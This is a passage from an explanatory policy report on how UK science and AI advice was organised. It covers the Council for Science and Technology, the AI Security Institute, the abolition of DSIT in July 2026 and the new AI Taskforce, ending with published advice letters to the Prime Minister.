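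| Position in government | Expert committee supported by GO-Science | Part of DSIT until July 2026 |

The CST could not have done AISI's job with the people it had. The taskforce's start-up budget of £100 million was more than 500 times the CST secretariat's running costs for 2012–13, although a start-up budget and a year's running costs are not directly comparable. AISI could tell ministers what a particular model had done in a test, while the CST could advise on questions that model testing could not answer, such as whether the country had enough chip designers or how data centres would affect energy supplies.

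AISI's access also had a drawback, because it depended on the cooperation of the companies whose products AISI tested. AISI also belonged to a department that wanted the UK to attract AI investment. The CST did not need access to unreleased models and had members from many fields, so it was well placed to ask whether voluntary testing was enough, but none of its main AI advice addresses that question.

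### Little recorded contact

Six of the Council for Science and Technology's meeting summaries, from June 2023 to December 2025, list no guest from the taskforce or AISI. The closest thing to a link was Dame Angela McLean, the GCSA. According to the Council's *Meeting summary, December 2023* (2024), she told members about attending the AI Safety Summit, and members discussed its outcomes with their US counterparts the following March. The resulting joint statement cites the Bletchley Declaration but does not name AISI, which was then a few months old.

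In its chip advice, the CST thanks five people from outside the council. They include Clifford, by then the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI Opportunities, and people from Arm, the British Business Bank and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. None is listed as coming from AISI. Neither Sunak's speech announcing AISI nor Clifford's account of the summit's main achievements mentions the CST.

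The CST's summaries are short, so informal contact with AISI could easily have gone unrecorded, and DSIT officials who observed CST meetings could have passed on AISI's findings. But the CST did invite other new bodies, including the Regulatory Innovation Office in June 2025 and ARIA that December. AISI's absence from a paper on training chip designers is unsurprising, because it had little to contribute. It is harder to explain why members did not hear from AISI before they discussed AI with the US president's advisers.

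### Where ministers got their advice

While DSIT existed, its officials were the usual source of advice on AI. SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that in January 2025 the Technology Secretary added a team focused on the economic side. This team, the AI Opportunities Unit, tracked progress on the government's main AI plan and regularly reported to the Technology Secretary. AISI, in the same department, supplied technical knowledge about advanced models.

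The Prime Minister also had a personal adviser on AI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), published that August, announced that AISI's chief technology officer would take the role. Leung would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and would split the working week between Downing Street and AISI. The job covered both realising the benefits of "transformative AI" and preparing for its impacts, so it overlapped with both the CST's economic advice and AISI's work on risk.

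This gave AISI much better access to the Prime Minister than the CST had. Apart from its yearly meeting, the CST relied mainly on letters and the GCSA. Leung could answer questions as they came up and knew what AISI's tests had found. However, Leung could not give the Prime Minister an independent opinion of AISI itself, including whether its tests were good enough or its budget well spent. A committee of outside experts such as the CST could have done that.

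## What changed when DSIT was abolished in July 2026?

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. Responsibility for AI strategy and for AISI moved to the centre of government, and most other AI work went to the business and culture departments. A new AI Taskforce now directs the government's AI strategy. The CST still advises the Prime Minister, but DSIT was its sponsor department, and it is unclear from the public record which department took over that role.

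### Where the AI work went

According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), the Financial Times first reported on 17 July that DSIT might be abolished. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, left their posts on the day Burnham took office.

The government set out the new structure on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) combines 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, runs it, according to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026). The business department took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department took over digital government.

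The fact sheet left many details open. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs complained that it was still unclear where DSIT's civil servants would go (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026). Three ministers gave a fuller breakdown in a letter of 8 September, which the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists among its correspondence. They were Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, based in the OPMC; Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary; and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. The table draws mainly on Koopman's account of the letter in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026).

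| Function | New home |
|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, in the OPMC |
| AISI | OPMC |
| AI adoption across the civil service | OPMC |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | BIST |
| Semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics | BIST |
| Digital government, cyber security, digital skills and broadband | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI Economics Institute | OPMC and the Treasury |

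BIST also took the Sovereign AI Unit, a minister told the House of Lords in July, according to Computer Weekly. The fact sheet had assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office rather than the OPMC, but the Cabinet Office and the OPMC overlap so much that this probably makes little practical difference.

Even the September letter left a few policy areas and corporate functions unassigned, and ministers hoped to assign them by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

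### The AI Taskforce

On 24 July, the government announced that Vallance would chair the AI Taskforce, four days after he left the science ministry. As GCSA from 2018 to 2023, he also co-chaired the CST. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce, attends Cabinet and holds a joint post in the OPMC and BIST.

According to the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce as a unit reports to Romeo and Narayan, while Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce's main purpose is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, and it also leads on bringing AI into public services. The government cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, as it had in 2023 for the group that became AISI.

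Both the Taskforce and the CST serve the Prime Minister, but the Taskforce deals only with AI and has the authority to implement decisions, while the CST covers many other subjects and can only advise. A Prime Minister who needs advice quickly will presumably ask Vallance first on most AI questions.

The Taskforce is less suited to telling the Prime Minister that the strategy is wrong, because it exists to deliver the Prime Minister's AI agenda and its chair was a minister until that week. The CST's members have no such stake in the strategy. Vallance knows from experience what the CST can do, which could encourage the Taskforce to use it, but neither the fact sheet nor the press release mentions the CST.

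The move also put AISI in the same office as a team whose job is to promote AI. AISI had a similar problem in DSIT, which wanted to attract AI investment. Its warnings should now reach the Prime Minister more easily, but AISI is also closer to the officials most eager to see AI adopted.

### GO-Science has a home, but the CST's sponsor is unclear

GO-Science moved to BIST. The 6 August version of its *About us* page describes it as part of BIST "for administrative purposes" but operationally independent, and still lists support for the CST among its duties. The GOV.UK record, *Government Office for Science*, updated on 4 August, lists BIST as GO-Science's only parent organisation. This largely restores the arrangement before 2023, when GO-Science was part of the business department.

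No official document since July seems to name a new sponsor for the Council for Science and Technology (CST). The council's *CST ways of working* (2024) and the January 2026 vacancy notice, *Council for Science and Technology Member*, both named DSIT. BIST is the most likely successor, because it houses the CST's secretariat and took over science policy, and because the business department sponsored the council before DSIT existed.

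The government page *Chris McDonald MP* lists the public bodies under BIST's science minister. In September the list included UKRI and ARIA but neither GO-Science nor the CST. Their absence doesn't prove that they are outside BIST, because such lists often omit expert committees and GO-Science may answer to the business secretary directly.

The gap probably has little effect on the CST's daily work, since sponsors have supervised it lightly and GO-Science still pays for its staff. It matters more for appointments, because the CST's documents were already inconsistent about whether the Prime Minister or the technology secretary chose its members, and the post of technology secretary no longer exists. The next round of appointments should show who chooses members in practice.

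The CST also needs a replacement for the DSIT officials who observed its meetings. BIST could easily send an official to cover science, but that official could not follow up discussions of AISI, public-sector adoption or digital government within a single department, as DSIT's observers could.

### Fewer committees to take up its advice

The Council for Science and Technology's terms of reference, as they appeared online in June, allow the Science and Technology Cabinet Committee to request advice, but that committee no longer existed by then. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) says the government replaced it in autumn 2025 with a digital and technology committee, which considered science and research as well as digital reform. Burnham abolished the new committee in early September 2026, when he cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees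 from 12 to seven.

No Cabinet committee now has a specific brief for science or technology. The CST can still take requests from the Prime Minister and individual ministers, so it keeps its main source of work. The change may matter more after the CST reports, because it specialises in problems that no single department can solve, and Cabinet committees make decisions that bind the whole government. Its advice on AI may now need action from the OPMC, BIST and the culture department, with no dedicated committee to settle disagreements between them. The 2021 review of the CST found that recommendations did better when one team was responsible for them.

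In September, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had scrutinised DSIT, became the Science and Technology Committee. Its formal remit covers only GO-Science, as it did before 2023, while a separate committee covers BIST. Because GO-Science is a small office, MPs may have more time to examine the science advice system, including the CST. But AISI and the AI Taskforce are outside the committee's formal remit.

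The committee has interpreted its job more broadly than that. On 4 September its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan, at both the Cabinet Office and BIST, about AI safety. She also asked how the government had assessed conflicts of interest before it let Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA while taking a senior job at the AI company Anthropic. On 15 September the committee held a hearing on the end of DSIT. Its witnesses included people from the Royal Society, the Campaign for Science and Engineering and the Institute for Government.

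### Was it worth breaking up DSIT?

The government argued that technology and innovation are not separate parts of the economy, and that DSIT's functions would achieve more inside the departments they affect. BIST would be able to support a company from basic research to expansion, with closer links to the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund.

Some prominent figures in science agreed. Huxiu reports that the Russell Group of leading universities thought the new structure could put research at the centre of national ambitions. Greg Clark, a former science minister, supported combining science with business. Supporters of the merger argued that DSIT had focused too much on AI and too little on research that industry needed. A former ministerial adviser saw a chance for a "fresh start" on science funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental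 policy redesign’* (2026).

The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, together with other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. Narayan's responsibilities are now split between two departments, and neither has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own AI development team. Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its adoption, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise public services when it was in the Cabinet Office.

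Vallance's direct line to the Prime Minister should help the Taskforce with reluctant departments, but BIST controls AI investment and infrastructure, and the culture department controls the digital service that many public bodies rely on. The Taskforce can write a strategy for all of this, but two other secretaries of state will have to carry out much of it.

The drawbacks are easier to predict than the benefits. Dunlop wrote that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. Onwurah made a similar point in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, citing operational delays after the Government Digital Service moved into DSIT in 2024.

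Science bodies worried mainly about the status of science in the merged department. Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, said in *Changes to government science department* that science must be "in no way a junior partner" in BIST, though he did not condemn the merger. University leaders feared that a business department would put short-term needs ahead of long-term research. DSIT's research budget for 2025–26 was £13.9 billion, more than three times the annual spending of the old business department. Science therefore makes up a large share of BIST's budget, but that could also make it a target for savings.

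Computing and statistics groups were more concerned about AI policy itself. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, said connecting research with industrial strategy could bring benefits but warned of disruption to AI governance. The Royal Statistical Society wrote to Narayan in August asking for someone to be clearly responsible for finding and closing gaps in AI regulation.

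### Advice since the change

The CST carried on writing to the Prime Minister. On 30 July, ten days after Burnham took office, it sent him a letter about the chemicals industry, though it had presumably prepared most of the letter under the previous government. Business Quarter's *Science advisers call for UK chemicals roadmap* (2026) reports that the CST recommended a dedicated minister and a roadmap within 12 months. It also complained that responsibilities for the sector were "fragmented across departmental agendas", according to Civil Service World's *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (2026).

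It raised a similar concern about AI. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* describes advice that the CST sent to the Minister for AI in July and published on 19 October. The CST defined AI sovereignty as enough influence over how AI is developed and used to meet the country's goals, gain economic and public value, and withstand pressure. It wanted the government to:

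- start with a clear overview of the UK's AI sector;
- improve the governance and coordination of decisions about AI;
- invest in skills, data and public trust;
- develop selected capabilities at home while keeping trusted access to leading foreign models.

It is unclear whether the CST sent this advice before or after DSIT closed, but the closure made the recommendation on coordination more pressing. The Taskforce is now responsible for strategy, the Sovereign AI Unit is part of BIST, and AISI, which has most of the government's experience of negotiating access to leading models, is in the OPMC.

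AISI's advice reached the public much faster. On 29 November its directors warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

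Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), and released it that afternoon. He called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and wanted a G20 deal in 2027. The CST's chemicals letter had taken nearly four weeks to appear, and its AI advice at least eleven. The AISI letter may have been released faster partly because it supported a case Burnham wanted to make, so it is weak evidence of how ministers would treat a warning they disliked.
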